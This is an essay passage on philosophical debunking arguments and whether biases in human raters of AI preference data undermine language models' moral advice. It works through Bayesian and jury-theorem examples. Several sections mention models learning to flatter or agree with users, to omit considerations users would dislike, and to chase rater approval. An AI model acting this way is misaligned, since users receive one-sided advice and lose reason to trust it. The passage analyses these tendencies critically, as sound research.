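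Researchers could test the second route directly with pairs of answers to dilemmas like the one about expenses. The longer answer would usually advise reporting the friend in one dataset and talking to the friend first in the other. Raters would judge both datasets, and researchers would train a separate copy of the same model on each set of votes. If the two copies then gave different advice on new dilemmas, the link between length and stance would have changed the model's moral position. The extra words would have to add no new considerations, so that the longer answers couldn't win by giving better reasons.

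## When does an irrelevant influence undermine a moral view?

An irrelevant influence undermines a moral view when learning about it gives someone good reason to think they went wrong. Showing that the influence exists isn't enough, because irrelevant factors shape almost everything people believe. Philosophers disagree about what counts as good reason to think one went wrong, and some doubt that the origin of a belief can ever provide it.

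The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it. The distinction separates sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", from sentences that are true because of how the world is. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen suspected that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and this disturbed him, since his choice of university was no reason to think the distinction sound.

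*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) treats Cohen's worry as a general puzzle, which also arises for people whose moral or political views come from their upbringing. If every irrelevant influence made a belief irrational, hardly any beliefs would be rational, but if none did, people could ignore even the news that someone had brainwashed them.

### Irrelevant influences and harmful ones

On Vavova's definition, a factor is an irrelevant influence for a person, with respect to their belief that p, if it meets two conditions:

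- it has influenced the person's belief that p, and
- it does not bear on whether p is true.

The same factor can therefore be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. If Elise grew up with certain views on gay rights because she was born in San Francisco, her birthplace is irrelevant to whether those views are true, but relevant to someone else's belief about where she was born.

Vavova separates the question of which influences on a belief are irrelevant from the question of which ones are a problem for it. Many irrelevant influences are harmless, as an example from Schechter's *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief* shows. Someone feels hungry, opens the fridge and sees that its light bulb has burned out. Hunger influenced the belief about the bulb and has nothing to do with the bulb's state, but the person has no reason to doubt what they saw. A definition that made all irrelevant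 influences harmful would get this case wrong. It would also rule out, without argument, the view of philosophers who think that such influences don't matter.

### Do origins matter in themselves?

Ronald Dworkin, one of those philosophers, argued that a person either has good reasons for a belief or doesn't, and that learning where the belief came from doesn't change those reasons. He imagined a well-off person who thinks justice requires higher taxes to help the poor, and who then learns that a hidden selfish motive produced this opinion. The opinion is about justice, and the person's motives were never part of the arguments for it. So the person can keep the opinion and count it as luck that self-interest led them to the truth. On Dworkin's view, a psychological discovery can affect a moral conclusion only when combined with a further moral premise.

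Vavova replies that this would let people dismiss even the most damning evidence of their own error. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt that belief, although the hypnosis has no bearing on where the capital is. An amateur who thinks a certain dinosaur was small should reconsider on learning that the world's experts disagree, even if the amateur happens to be right. According to Vavova, Dworkin accepted these consequences of his view. He was right that psychology alone can't show what justice requires, but evidence about how well someone was thinking does bear on how confident they should be about justice.

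Roger White, also a sceptic, argues that a belief's origins matter only because they reveal disagreement. On White's view, Cohen should worry because equally able people at Harvard reject the distinction. White also considers a version of the case in which Harvard has no graduate students, but would have produced opponents of the distinction if it had any. He accepts that Cohen should still worry, and attributes this to the disagreement that would have existed.

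Vavova objects that someone could always disagree, so merely possible disagreement can't explain why some origins of belief are worse than others. An origin can also be troubling when nobody disagrees, as it would be if a dictator brainwashed everyone into the same belief. She concludes that disagreement and irrelevant influence are two kinds of evidence of error, and that either can reveal the other.

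In *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, Silva (2016) also argues against White, using the example of Reggie, a religious believer. Reggie notices that his arguments for God's existence mostly persuade people who grew up in religious communities like his, and realises that he would have rejected them had he grown up elsewhere. Most people would not blame him for becoming slightly less confident. White could agree that Reggie is blameless but insist that he is responding to something that only looks like a reason. Silva argues that this explanation fails, and that lowering one's confidence is reasonable in such cases because the discovery actually reduces one's justification. Reggie's story can't settle the matter by itself, since he has also met many unbelievers, and White could say that their disagreement is what reduces his justification.

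Some philosophers respond instead with permissivism, the view that the same evidence can support more than one rational conclusion. If thoughtful people can rationally disagree about abortion, then learning that a different upbringing would have led to a different view may seem harmless. But permissivism removes only some reasons for worry because, as Vavova points out, a person can still violate their own standards. For example, someone who values consistency might learn that wishful thinking had led them to accept inconsistent beliefs.

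### Evidence of error

Vavova's own test comes from an imagined experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, and leave convinced that the therapy works. The experimenters then tell you that the video contained subliminal messages for half of the participants, and that everyone who saw the messages interpreted the data as the messages suggested. They can't tell you which group you were in.

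You have evidence of a 50% chance that you were primed. You can't justifiably dismiss that chance by reasoning that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have been lucky enough to see the harmless video. The experimenter also believes in pet therapy, but she can reasonably dismiss the possibility that someone has primed her, as she can the possibility that she is a brain in a vat, because she has no evidence for it.

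Vavova concludes from this that people must revise their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. "Mistaken" covers being irrational, unreliable or overconfident as well as having a false belief. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or on the arguments for it. This principle doesn't determine the size or even the direction of the revision, because both depend on what the influence did.

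Vavova tests the principle on several versions of Cohen's case. In one, each university hires a new chef, and one of the two chefs secretly drugs the food, causing false beliefs in those who eat it. Cohen doesn't know which university got that chef, so he is in the same position as the participant in the experiment and should lose confidence.

Cohen's actual situation is less clear, but Vavova thinks he should probably worry too. He regarded Oxford and Harvard as equally good, and his years at Oxford didn't change his mind about that. If there is a fact about whether the distinction is sound, one group must be wrong, and nothing apart from the disputed arguments suggests that it is Harvard's.

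In another version, students tend to adopt the opinions of charismatic teachers. Suppose Harvard's W. V. Quine, a famous critic of the distinction, was very charismatic and A. J. Ayer at Oxford was dull. Cohen would then have a reason to trust his Oxford training that doesn't depend on his view of the distinction. He would still have believed the opposite if he had gone to Harvard, but this would no longer be a reason for doubt.

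White also objected that asking for independent support leads to general scepticism, because nobody can show, without relying on any of their own beliefs, that they are not a brain in a vat. Vavova agrees that a principle requiring people to prove their reliability in this way would be too strong. Her principle requires only that they respond to positive evidence of unreliability.

She accepts that the principle doesn't apply when a doubt covers everything a person believes, because setting all those beliefs aside would leave nothing to assess the evidence with. This exception avoids scepticism, but it also means that the test gives the least guidance where an influence is most pervasive.

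### Why sweeping debunking arguments tend to fail

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because of how it came about, without showing that it is false. *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* (Kumar and May, 2019) sets out the usual form:

1. A certain process is the main basis for a set of moral beliefs.
2. That process is defective, for instance because it is unreliable or insensitive to evidence.
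3. Therefore, those beliefs are unjustified.

The first premise is empirical and the second is normative, so the argument doesn't derive a moral conclusion from psychology alone. The normative premise is the further premise Dworkin demands. For example, researchers might discover that unconscious racial bias leads people to judge Black defendants more harshly. This would undermine those judgments only with the added premise that race by itself is irrelevant to blame. The argument succeeds if this premise is more plausible than the judgments it challenges, and here it clearly is.

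Kumar and May argue that attempts to debunk all moral beliefs, or a very large group of them, face a debunker's dilemma. Influences that are clearly defective are usually too weak to be the main basis for the beliefs, while those that are strong enough usually aren't clearly defective.

Framing effects illustrate the first problem. People's answers to moral dilemmas can change with the order of the dilemmas or the choice between words with the same meaning, though neither is morally relevant. But according to a meta-analysis that Kumar and May cite, about 80% of people's moral intuitions stay the same when the framing changes, even leaving out studies that found no effect. When answers shift, the average usually stays on the same side of the scale. The effects also appear mainly in difficult dilemmas about which people were already unsure. Kumar and May know of no experiment suggesting that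 a change of wording would lead people to approve of deliberately poisoning an innocent colleague.

The 80% figure is less reassuring for someone who has just judged a difficult dilemma, because there may be roughly a one in five chance that another framing would have reversed their answer. By Vavova's standard, this is a reason to be less confident. Kumar and May accept that confidence may fall slightly, but they deny that the belief becomes unjustified.

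Incidental disgust, such as disgust at a bad smell in the room, has an even weaker effect. Some experiments found that it makes people judge actions slightly more harshly. On a scale from 1 (not at all wrong) to 100 (extremely wrong), the average rating might rise from 5 to 15, so people would still consider the action more or less acceptable. A second meta-analysis found a small effect that was no longer significant after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Disgust at the action itself may influence people much more, but it can be a response to something morally relevant, such as cheating or hypocrisy, in which case the process is no longer clearly defective.

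Evolution illustrates the second problem. Natural selection has plausibly had a large influence on moral beliefs, and it favours whatever helps creatures survive and reproduce, whether or not that is morally right. But evolution gave people concerns about harm, fairness, loyalty and returning favours, and people form their moral beliefs from these concerns, not by asking what would help them reproduce. The concerns don't look irrelevant to morality.

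Kumar and May compare this to a child who learns what is wrong from a parent's anger. Making a parent angry has no obvious connection to moral truth. But if the parent usually gets angry about lying, stealing and hitting, the child will learn something about morality.

One objection is that this reply assumes that harm and fairness matter, which is what the debunker doubts. Kumar and May respond that debunkers must also make assumptions about morality. If morality might turn out to require staring at the sun all day, nobody could tell whether evolution had led people towards the truth or away from it. They admit that evolution may be a harder problem for those who think moral truths are entirely independent of how people think, feel and act, and they set that view aside.

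Kumar and May generalise the dilemma from a handful of arguments, and they grant that some sweeping argument could escape it. But their explanation for the pattern is plausible. Moral beliefs vary widely and have many causes, so a single process is unlikely to be both a major cause of all of them and defective in every case.

### Comparing pairs of judgments

Kumar and May think that debunking works better on a small scale, when it targets a pair of judgments about similar cases:

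1. A certain difference between the cases is the main reason why a person judges them differently.
2. That difference is morally irrelevant.
3. Therefore, the person is unjustified in holding one or both of the judgments.

This suits experimental psychology, because it is very hard to find everything that leads people to condemn an action but much easier to change one detail of a story and see whether their judgment changes.

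Kumar and May give the example of a study of parole decisions, in which judges granted about 65% of applications just after a meal and almost none just before one. If hunger explains the difference, the judges aren't justified in believing that applicants heard after a meal deserve parole and those heard before it don't. The figures are equally consistent with hungry judges being too harsh, as many commentators concluded, and with judges being too lenient after eating. Kumar and May also warn against relying on a single study. The argument works only if the applications heard before and after meals were alike in other respects, which a difference in approval rates doesn't establish.

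Sometimes a person has independent grounds for one of the two judgments. Peter Singer argued that anyone who thinks they must save a child drowning in front of them should also think they must help starving children abroad. One experiment suggests that people judge these cases differently only because of physical distance. If so, they should treat the cases alike, but they could do this by deciding that neither rescue is a duty. Singer's conclusion also requires the duty to save the drowning child to be more certain than the permission to ignore the distant ones.

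These arguments also depend on how we describe the difference. Most people think it is acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone off a bridge to stop the trolley. The psychologist Joshua Greene suggested that people respond to whether the killer uses the force of their own muscles, which seems irrelevant. But the results show that muscular force affects people's judgments mainly when the killer also acts deliberately and uses the victim's death as a means. Described in full, the factor resembles the legal idea of battery, and it is much less obvious that people should ignore it.

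### Causes that lead to good reasoning

In *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, Demaree-Cotton challenges an assumption that many debunkers and their critics tend to make, which is that if someone would have reached a different moral judgment without an irrelevant factor, the process behind the judgment must be defective. The paper responds to a book by May, but the assumption also appears in the discussion of framing effects above, which focused on how often people's answers change. Demaree-Cotton's earlier work, which supplied the 80% figure, relied on it too.

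Suppose an experimenter makes a participant angry about something unrelated, then asks whether a character in a story acted wrongly. The anger makes morality seem important to the participant, who thinks carefully about whether there is a victim, whether the victim's suffering is unjust, and what part the character played in it, and concludes that the character acted wrongly. If the experimenter had made the participant cheerful instead, the participant would have daydreamed about the weekend and absent-mindedly decided that the character did nothing wrong.

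A person's moral judgment about a story can depend entirely on an irrelevant mood and still come from careful reasoning about relevant facts. Demaree-Cotton argues that such a judgment is justified. The mood is a cause of the judgment but not its basis, meaning the considerations the person actually relied on. A large effect in an experiment is therefore not enough to debunk a belief. One must show that the irrelevant factor produced a bad way of thinking, such as motivated reasoning or an unreliable rule of thumb.

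The objection means that debunkers need stronger evidence. Every belief depends on many irrelevant facts about where a person was born, what they have experienced and how they feel that day. If such dependence were enough to debunk a belief, these influences would add up to a case against nearly all moral beliefs. Kumar and May's dilemma would then do little to protect those beliefs, since it applies to influences one at a time.

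Demaree-Cotton also considers a less clear case, in which anger makes someone notice an injustice they would otherwise have missed. The same anger might lead them to overlook an excuse, so that every consideration they relied on was relevant but the selection was one-sided. Whether the influence is harmful then depends on what they missed as well as what they noticed. Demaree-Cotton presents these cases as hypothetical and doesn't suggest that anger usually works this way.

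People often don't know how a mood affected them. Suppose the angry participant reasoned well but then learns that anger makes half of all participants careless. The reasoning is no worse, but the participant now has some evidence of error, like someone who may have seen the subliminal messages. So a belief with a good origin can become less secure when its holder receives misleading information about that origin. Schechter similarly distinguishes the actual history of a mental state from what a person learns about it.

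### How much confidence should a person lose?

In *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, Yeo asks how far a person's confidence in a moral belief should fall, whereas these debates often treat a belief as either justified or not. In Yeo's model, a moral intuition works like a medical test. A positive result is evidence of disease only if sick patients get it more often than healthy ones. Likewise, the intuition that an action is wrong is evidence that it is wrong only if people are more likely to have the intuition when the action is wrong than when it isn't.

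Let h be a moral claim, such as that one should talk to a dishonest friend before reporting them. Let T be the chance that a person has the intuition that h if h is true, and F the chance that they have it if h is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, then gives:

confidence in h = T × prior / (T × prior + F × (1 − prior))

The prior is the person's confidence before they take the intuition into account. Yeo sets it at 0.5, so h is as likely to be true as false, and supposes intuitions are good evidence, with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1. Once the person takes the intuition into account, their confidence should be 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. Learning about the intuition's origin changes T, F or both.

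| What the person learns about the intuition | T | F | Confidence in h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| They could easily have lacked it even if h were true | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| They could easily have had it even if h were false | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| They were equally likely to have it either way | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| They were more likely to have it if h were false | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.27 |

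T and F each change by 0.4 in the second and third rows, but the change in F does much more damage because it lowers the ratio of T to F further. The ratio starts at 9. Lowering T to 0.5 reduces it to 5, while raising F to 0.5 reduces it to 1.8. Yeo proves that small changes in F always matter more than equal changes in T, as long as the intuition was initially some evidence for h. Learning that one would have had an intuition anyway is therefore more damaging than learning that one might easily have missed it.

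The model explains Cohen's worry. If studying at Oxford guaranteed that he would accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, studying at Harvard guaranteed that he would reject it, and he had chosen between them by tossing a coin, then he was equally likely to accept the distinction whether or not it was sound. His acceptance would be no evidence that the distinction was sound, and his confidence should return to the prior. In reality, each university only made him more likely to adopt its view, so he should lose less confidence.

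It also gives figures for the pet therapy experiment. Suppose the subliminal messages favoured pet therapy and always worked, and people who didn't see them read the data with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1. With a 50% chance of having seen the messages, T becomes 0.95 and F becomes 0.55, so confidence should fall from 0.9 to about 0.63. It should fall to 0.72 with a 30% chance and to 0.57 with a 70% chance. Vavova's principle implies that confidence should fall further as the chance rises, but doesn't specify how far.

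The effect of debunking an intuition depends on how much weight a person gave it and on the prior. Someone who never treated the intuition as evidence has no reason to lower their confidence, and someone who gave it too little weight might even have to raise theirs. If other arguments had already made h 80% likely, discovering that the intuition is worthless would return confidence to 80%. Yeo warns against using this as an easy defence, because the prior is meant to be a starting point that both sides accept.

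Yeo chose the numbers for illustration, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure such numbers for moral claims. A doctor can estimate how often a test is right by using it on patients whose condition is already known. Checking moral intuitions this way requires assuming that some moral answers are correct, as Kumar and May's debunkers also had to.

Bourget and Mendelovici (2023), in *Debunking Debunking*, defend a similar test. They argue that a justification loses all its force when a person learns that it is no more likely to hold if the belief is true than if it is false. In one of their examples, Carlos thinks Bob is a good student because Bob got an A in Alice's class, but then finds out that Alice gives everyone an A. Bob would have received the grade whether or not he was a good student, so it no longer supports Carlos's belief.

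The test applies to each justification separately, so a belief can remain justified even if its origin is absurd. Bourget and Mendelovici describe a woman called Gabby who had never seen a Gala apple when a random cosmic event gave her an unshakeable belief that ripe ones are red. She later sees many red Gala apples. They argue that learning about the cosmic event doesn't undermine her belief, because the apples she has seen support it, even though seeing them didn't cause it.

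Kumar and May might disagree, because their schema concerns whether someone holds a belief for good reasons, and Gabby's good reasons don't explain why she holds her belief. But even if her belief is defective in that sense, she shouldn't give it up. The same applies to a moral view that someone absorbed in childhood and later found good arguments for, provided the childhood influence didn't also distort how they assessed those arguments.

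### Can one debunk a disposition?

People's moral character includes their beliefs, but also what they want, what they fear, what makes them angry and how they habitually treat others. Schechter argues that learning the origins of many of these states can undermine them by making them less rational to have. For example, someone might learn that their fear of lizards comes from a false memory that researchers implanted, or that their intense anger at a friend is really due to something in early childhood. Headaches, by contrast, aren't rational or irrational, so learning what caused one can't debunk it.

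On Schechter's account, a state is open to debunking if it can be fitting, which roughly means correct. What makes a state fitting depends on what kind of state it is, and he offers these standards as plausible suggestions:

| State | When it is fitting |
|---|---|
| Belief | It is true |
| Method of reasoning | It tends to lead to true beliefs |
| Fear | There is a real danger |
| Anger | Its target is responsible for wrongly harming something the person cares about |
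| Desire for something as a means | It is a good means to what the person ultimately wants |

Learning the origin of a belief or emotion can undermine it by making it harder to explain how the person could have ended up with a fitting one. Suppose someone learned all they know about Jupiter's moon Europa from an astrobiologist. The scientist's expertise explains how those beliefs could be true. If the person discovers that the scientist enjoys misleading the public, that explanation becomes much less plausible. Similarly, someone who finds out that researchers implanted their fear of lizards no longer has reason to think that the fear was a response to danger.

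Schechter prefers this account to one based on irrelevant influences, because irrelevant influences are everywhere and most, like the hunger that led someone to open the fridge, do no harm. Vavova also accepts that most are harmless, so they mainly disagree about what makes the others harmful. Vavova looks for independent evidence of error, while Schechter looks for reason to think there is no good explanation of how someone could have gotten things right.

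One objection is that people can't stop fearing or wanting something just by deciding to. Schechter replies that they can't change their beliefs that way either, and that they can distance themselves from a desire or emotion by not acting on it. Another objection is that debunking a fear is just debunking the belief that there is danger. Schechter answers that the fear and the belief lose their rationality in parallel, for the same reason, and that there is no obvious reason to treat the belief as more basic.

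Whether desires for something for its own sake can be debunked is more controversial. Philosophers who follow David Hume hold that such desires can't be rational or irrational, which would make them immune to debunking. Schechter disagrees. He gives the example of someone who wants to dance like a chicken for its own sake, and then learns that a hypnotist at a party planted the desire. He suggests that such a desire is fitting only if it is authentically the person's own.

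Habits of conduct are harder still to debunk. Schechter says that debunking extends to patterns of action and to social practices, but doesn't propose a standard of fittingness for them. Suppose a woman rarely criticises her friends, and realises that she learned this as a child from living with a bad-tempered parent. If she holds back because she fears her friends' reactions, she now has reason to doubt that the fear is fitting. But the origin of her restraint doesn't show whether it is kind or deprives her friends of advice they need. To debunk the habit itself, one would need a moral view about when people owe their friends candour.

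## Do the findings about raters meet that test?

The findings about raters meet the test for some of what models say about morality, but not for most of it. They give people good reason to discount a model's support for their side of a conflict and to give little weight to how firmly it states a moral view, but they don't justify dismissing its moral views as a whole.

### Whose confidence is at stake?

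A debunking argument lowers the confidence of people who had treated the debunked thing as evidence. For AI models, these are mainly people who hold a moral belief partly because of a model's answer. Suppose someone asks a model whether to report a friend who pads expense claims, gets a yes, and becomes more confident that they should. If raters would have rewarded that answer whether or not it was right, the added confidence has no basis.

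A person who checks the model's reasons and finds them good is at less risk. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, point out that being convinced by a model's reasons can help people grow morally and intellectually. But this protection is incomplete, because a user can check only the reasons the model gives. If training taught the model to leave out what the user would dislike, its advice could be one-sided even if every reason it gave were sound.

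A model might also come to doubt its own values. Dale and Saad (2024) warn in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* that training AIs to respond to debunking arguments could lead them to question any attempt to align them with human values.

### Debunking arguments about AI

Dale and Saad write mainly about evolution. If natural selection shaped human values without tracking moral truth, those values may be unjustified, and developers who align AI with human preferences may pass any mistakes on to the AI. In 2024, they found no discussion of this problem in the alignment literature.

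They consider debunking arguments against all human values at once the least plausible kind, because rejecting such an argument may be more reasonable than giving up so many beliefs. They take narrower arguments more seriously, such as one against the view that animals matter less than people. They worry about human feedback because they think it would be foolhardy to rest a high-stakes decision on how an ordinary adult, untrained in debunking arguments, would respond to one. This worry is separate from concerns about length or flattery. They suggest using feedback to train AIs to ask a human overseer before taking any high-stakes action.

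*Against Coercion* (2026) comes closer to debunking what raters teach in general. It argues that raters are usually not ethics experts and often struggle to judge complex arguments, so training rewards superficial formatting, apparent confidence and raters' biases "rather than normative ground truth". As a result, it argues, the model learns shortcuts to approval instead of a coherent ethical framework.

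For this argument to debunk a model's moral views, such features would also have to be the main basis for those views, and the evidence suggests they are not. In the *Value Drifts* experiments, the largest changes in models' positions came before preference-based training, and some leanings in reward models go back to pretraining. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers, so they were not rewarding only surface features.

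*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) gives another reason to doubt the sweeping version. Leading models wrote rubrics for assessing moral analyses of particular cases, and these covered 83% to 89% of the considerations in rubrics written by people. A model that had learned only tricks for winning approval would be unlikely to do so well. But listing considerations is easier than weighing them, and a model that can identify the objections to a user's plan may still not mention them.

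Someone might argue instead that training fully explains a model's moral statements, so those statements are not evidence of anything. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines arguments of this form about AI minds, which it calls "superfluity" arguments. According to one, a model's reports of conscious experience don't show that it is conscious, because training on human descriptions of experience is enough to explain the reports.

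The same argument is weaker for morality. Raters may have rewarded honest advice because they recognised that honesty matters, in which case the explanation from training includes a link to the truth. A debunker needs to show that raters would have rewarded the same advice even if it had been wrong.

None of these works examines the rewarded features separately. Doing so means extending tests that Vavova, Kumar and May, and Yeo developed for people's own beliefs, and those writers are not responsible for the results.

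### A verdict on each feature

Each feature raises two questions: whether it bears on moral truth, and whether it strongly affects the moral content of a model's answers. According to the debunker's dilemma, clearly irrelevant features will usually have only a minor effect.

| Feature | Is it irrelevant to moral truth? | Does it strongly affect moral content? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Yes, unless the extra words add reasons | No direct evidence |
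| Confident tone | Yes, as to which position is right | Probably affects how firmly models speak, but there is no evidence about positions |
| Fatigue and strain | Yes | Nobody has measured this |
| Raters' backgrounds | Depends on the raters' role | Modest effects in one training experiment |
| Agreement with the user | Not if raters agree because the user is right | Yes for flattery, unclear for positions |

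Length fits the prediction best, since raters' preference for it is slight and nobody has shown that it favours any moral position.

Raters' preference for confidence could make a model's firmness less informative without discrediting its advice. A model that has learned hedging loses votes might say "You should definitely report your friend" almost as often when the case for reporting is weak as when it is strong. The word "definitely" would then be poor evidence that the case is strong, but the advice to report could still be right and worth taking seriously.

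Nobody knows whether the effect of fatigue is minor. *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi, 2023) offers a useful way to think about such cases. It separates "doomed" cases, in which a person should revise a belief at once, from "innocuous" ones, which give no cause for concern. Between them are "gray" cases, in which an irrelevant influence is worrying but may not be enough reason to give up the belief. A gray case gives a person reason to investigate, but not a duty to.

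In Yarandi's example, a historian named Jane has drawn a conclusion from documents in a library. She then hears that someone has planted forgeries in one of the city's more than 800 libraries. This isn't enough reason to abandon her conclusion, but it justifies a phone call to check whether her library was affected. She has much stronger reason to abandon it when she learns that over 90% of the historical documents in her own library were forgeries. The findings about tired raters resemble the first report. Developers who have records of who rated what, and when, can check whether tiredness affected their own data.

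### When a rater's background is a distortion

Whether a rater's background distorts a rating depends on the rater's role. Coyne describes three roles, and one of them, providing evidence, can involve evidence about facts or about a community's views, so there are four cases.

| What raters do | What their background contributes | When it distorts the result |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Similarity to the designers may help raters predict what they would choose | When it leads raters to choose differently from the designers |
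| Provide evidence about moral facts | Experience may help them notice harms that others miss | When it leads them to misjudge the case |
| Provide evidence about a community's views | It is part of what the ratings should capture | When some groups are over- or underrepresented |
| Exercise authority as representatives | It helps make the panel representative | When the panel doesn't represent the public |

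OpenAI's researchers gave raters the first role when they trained InstructGPT, an early model that learned from human feedback. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject candidates for the rating job who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Someone who takes moral advice from a model trained this way is relying mostly on the designers' judgment, which the raters only pass on. So learning about the raters' backgrounds should matter less than learning about the designers'.

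If raters provide evidence about moral facts, a varied group may be better than a representative one. Coyne refers to standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular social position can sometimes know things outsiders tend to miss. For example, people who face a certain kind of insult may be better at anticipating its harm. In that case, the finding that women and men rate toxicity differently doesn't debunk either group's ratings.

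Kumar and May's warning about how to describe a difference also applies here. Someone who supports affirmative action for Black applicants but not for white ones may seem to be responding to skin colour, which looks irrelevant, but may actually be responding to a history of mistreatment, which is much less obviously irrelevant. Similarly, "Black raters scored the answers higher" makes the difference sound like a bias, whereas "raters with different experiences of prejudice scored them differently" does not. The second description isn't automatically correct, because experience can also mislead people.

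Coyne thinks a lone rater has no authority, but a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the designers consent to be bound by their choices. Designers who remove raters for disagreeing with them destroy the independence this authority depends on. But a user who hears that such a group approved a model's advice on loyalty learns only that the advice is politically legitimate, and may learn little about loyalty.

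Coyne calls the choice between these roles "effectively a metaethical question", meaning that it depends on what, if anything, makes moral claims true. Coyne argues that designers should not treat ratings as evidence at all on questions where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the matter. It follows that a user would be wrong to treat a model's view on such a question as evidence, even if the model's raters had no biases.

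Debunking can also affect who should be a rater. Dale and Saad suggest that if a debunked belief about insiders and outsiders thoroughly shaped someone's preferences, developers might have reason not to count those preferences. Debunking could instead remove a reason for excluding someone, if that reason came from prejudice. But developers would first need to debunk the particular belief, because knowing that a rater belongs to a certain group would not be enough.

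### If moral truth depends on people's attitudes

Some philosophers think that moral truths depend on people's attitudes. If so, morality may resemble etiquette. Showing that a rule about greetings arose by historical accident doesn't debunk it, because a different history would have produced a different rule. If morality works like etiquette, differences between raters' backgrounds look less like distortions and may reflect the attitudes that make moral claims true.

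This would not make every vote reliable. Kumar and May note that any plausible account of morality leaves room for mistakes, even one on which moral truth depends on people's responses. Very few people believe that an action becomes right because someone defended it at greater length, so a vote for the longer answer may not express the rater's moral attitude. The raters who gave very different scores to identical answers can't have expressed a settled attitude both times.

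On one version of this view, constructivism, moral truths are the conclusions people would reach from their own attitudes after careful reflection with full information. Dale and Saad give the example of someone who believes wasting food is always wrong. If they would drop the belief after learning certain facts about evolution, those facts are evidence against it. The same reasoning can apply to flattery. A rater who supported a friend's dishonesty because the answer was flattering might withdraw the vote on realising this. If so, the vote is a poor guide even to the rater's own considered view.

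It also matters whose attitudes count. If moral truth is relative to a community, a model trained mainly on American votes might describe American morality correctly but mislead a user in India. To avoid this, it would need raters from that user's community, even if its American raters had made no mistakes. If everyone's attitudes count together, the raters would have to represent everyone.

### How much is one vote worth?

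Raters' preference for agreement with the user is harder to assess than their preference for length. There are grounds for debunking it only if the rater just liked to see a user supported, and a vote doesn't show whether that was the reason or whether the rater thought the user was right.

Yeo's model treats a person's own intuition as evidence. One can use the same formula for another person's vote, as in the following example with illustrative numbers. Let h be the claim that one should talk to the dishonest friend before reporting them, and start with a confidence in h of 0.5. Suppose a rater with no bias would choose the answer that recommends talking first 70% of the time if h is true and 30% of the time if it is false. A vote for that answer should raise confidence in h to:

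0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7

Now suppose the user has already said that talking first is the right thing to do, and the rater tends to favour agreement. The rater would choose the same answer 75% of the time if h is true and 60% of the time if it is false. The vote now raises confidence only to:

0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.56

The vote is still evidence, but it raises confidence by 6 points instead of 20. A vote against the user's view would be more informative. This rater would vote against it 25% of the time if h is true and 40% of the time if h is false, so such a vote should lower confidence by 12 points, to about 0.38. If a model has learned the same tendency from its raters, users should pay more attention when it disagrees with them than when it agrees.

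These numbers are for a severe bias, but a rater can like an irrelevant feature and still judge the advice nearly as well as one who doesn't. Suppose the answer recommending a talk is the longer one, and the rater would choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. This preference multiplies the odds of choosing the answer that recommends a talk by 1.5, whether or not h is true.

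| Influence on the rater | Chance of choosing the answer if h is true | Chance if h is false | Confidence in h after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 0.70 |
| A taste for length, added to the rater's judgment | 78% | 39% | 0.67 |
| A taste for agreement that partly replaces judgment | 75% | 60% | 0.56 |
| A taste for agreement that decides every vote | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

The preference for length barely reduces the value of the vote. A preference for agreement would do equally little damage if it were only as strong as the average preference in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, about 59% excluding ties, and didn't otherwise affect the rater's judgment. In the third row, the vote is worth much less because the rater's choice depends only weakly on whether h is true. This contrast is close to Demaree-Cotton's point that an influence on someone's answer doesn't by itself show that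 they reasoned badly.

Preference data don't reveal which row is closest to the truth, because measuring these percentages would require knowing which moral answers are right.

### Why shared mistakes matter more than random ones

According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and adding voters brings it closer to certainty. With 1,001 independent raters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time, but if each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is almost never right.

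Random mistakes rarely cause such a reversal. If half of the 1,001 raters stop paying attention and choose at random, average accuracy falls from 55% to 52.5%, and the majority is still right about 94% of the time. If instead only a fifth of the raters follow a shared cue, such as a confident tone, that favours the wrong answer, average accuracy falls to 44%, and the majority is almost always wrong.

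Raters can also make mistakes together without all following the same cue. *Bridging Dependence* (2026), a paper on the jury theorem, notes that correlated errors and systematic biases can erode a majority's advantage or reverse it. In the earlier illustration, correlated votes made 1,000 raters worth only about 48 independent ones. If each of those 48 is right 55% of the time, their majority vote is right only about three times in four. Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that errors in panels of AI judges were so closely correlated that nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

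The theorem applies only loosely to reward models, since many prompts have a single rater and so no majority. Instead, the reward model pools ratings by learning patterns across many prompts. Random mistakes on different prompts largely cancel out, but the model can learn a preference that raters share, such as a liking for agreement.

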